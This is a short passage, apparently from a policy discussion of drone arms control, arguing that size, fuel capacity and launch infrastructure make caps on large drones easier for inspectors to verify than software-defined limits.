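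Weight, fuel capacity and payload are easier to check, because an inspector can measure them and a software update cannot change them. Large drones often need a rail, a tube or a runway, which inspectors can count, while a small quadcopter can take off from any car park. A minimum size would therefore make a cap on numbers easier to enforce, as long as it also applied to smaller weapons that the large drones carry.
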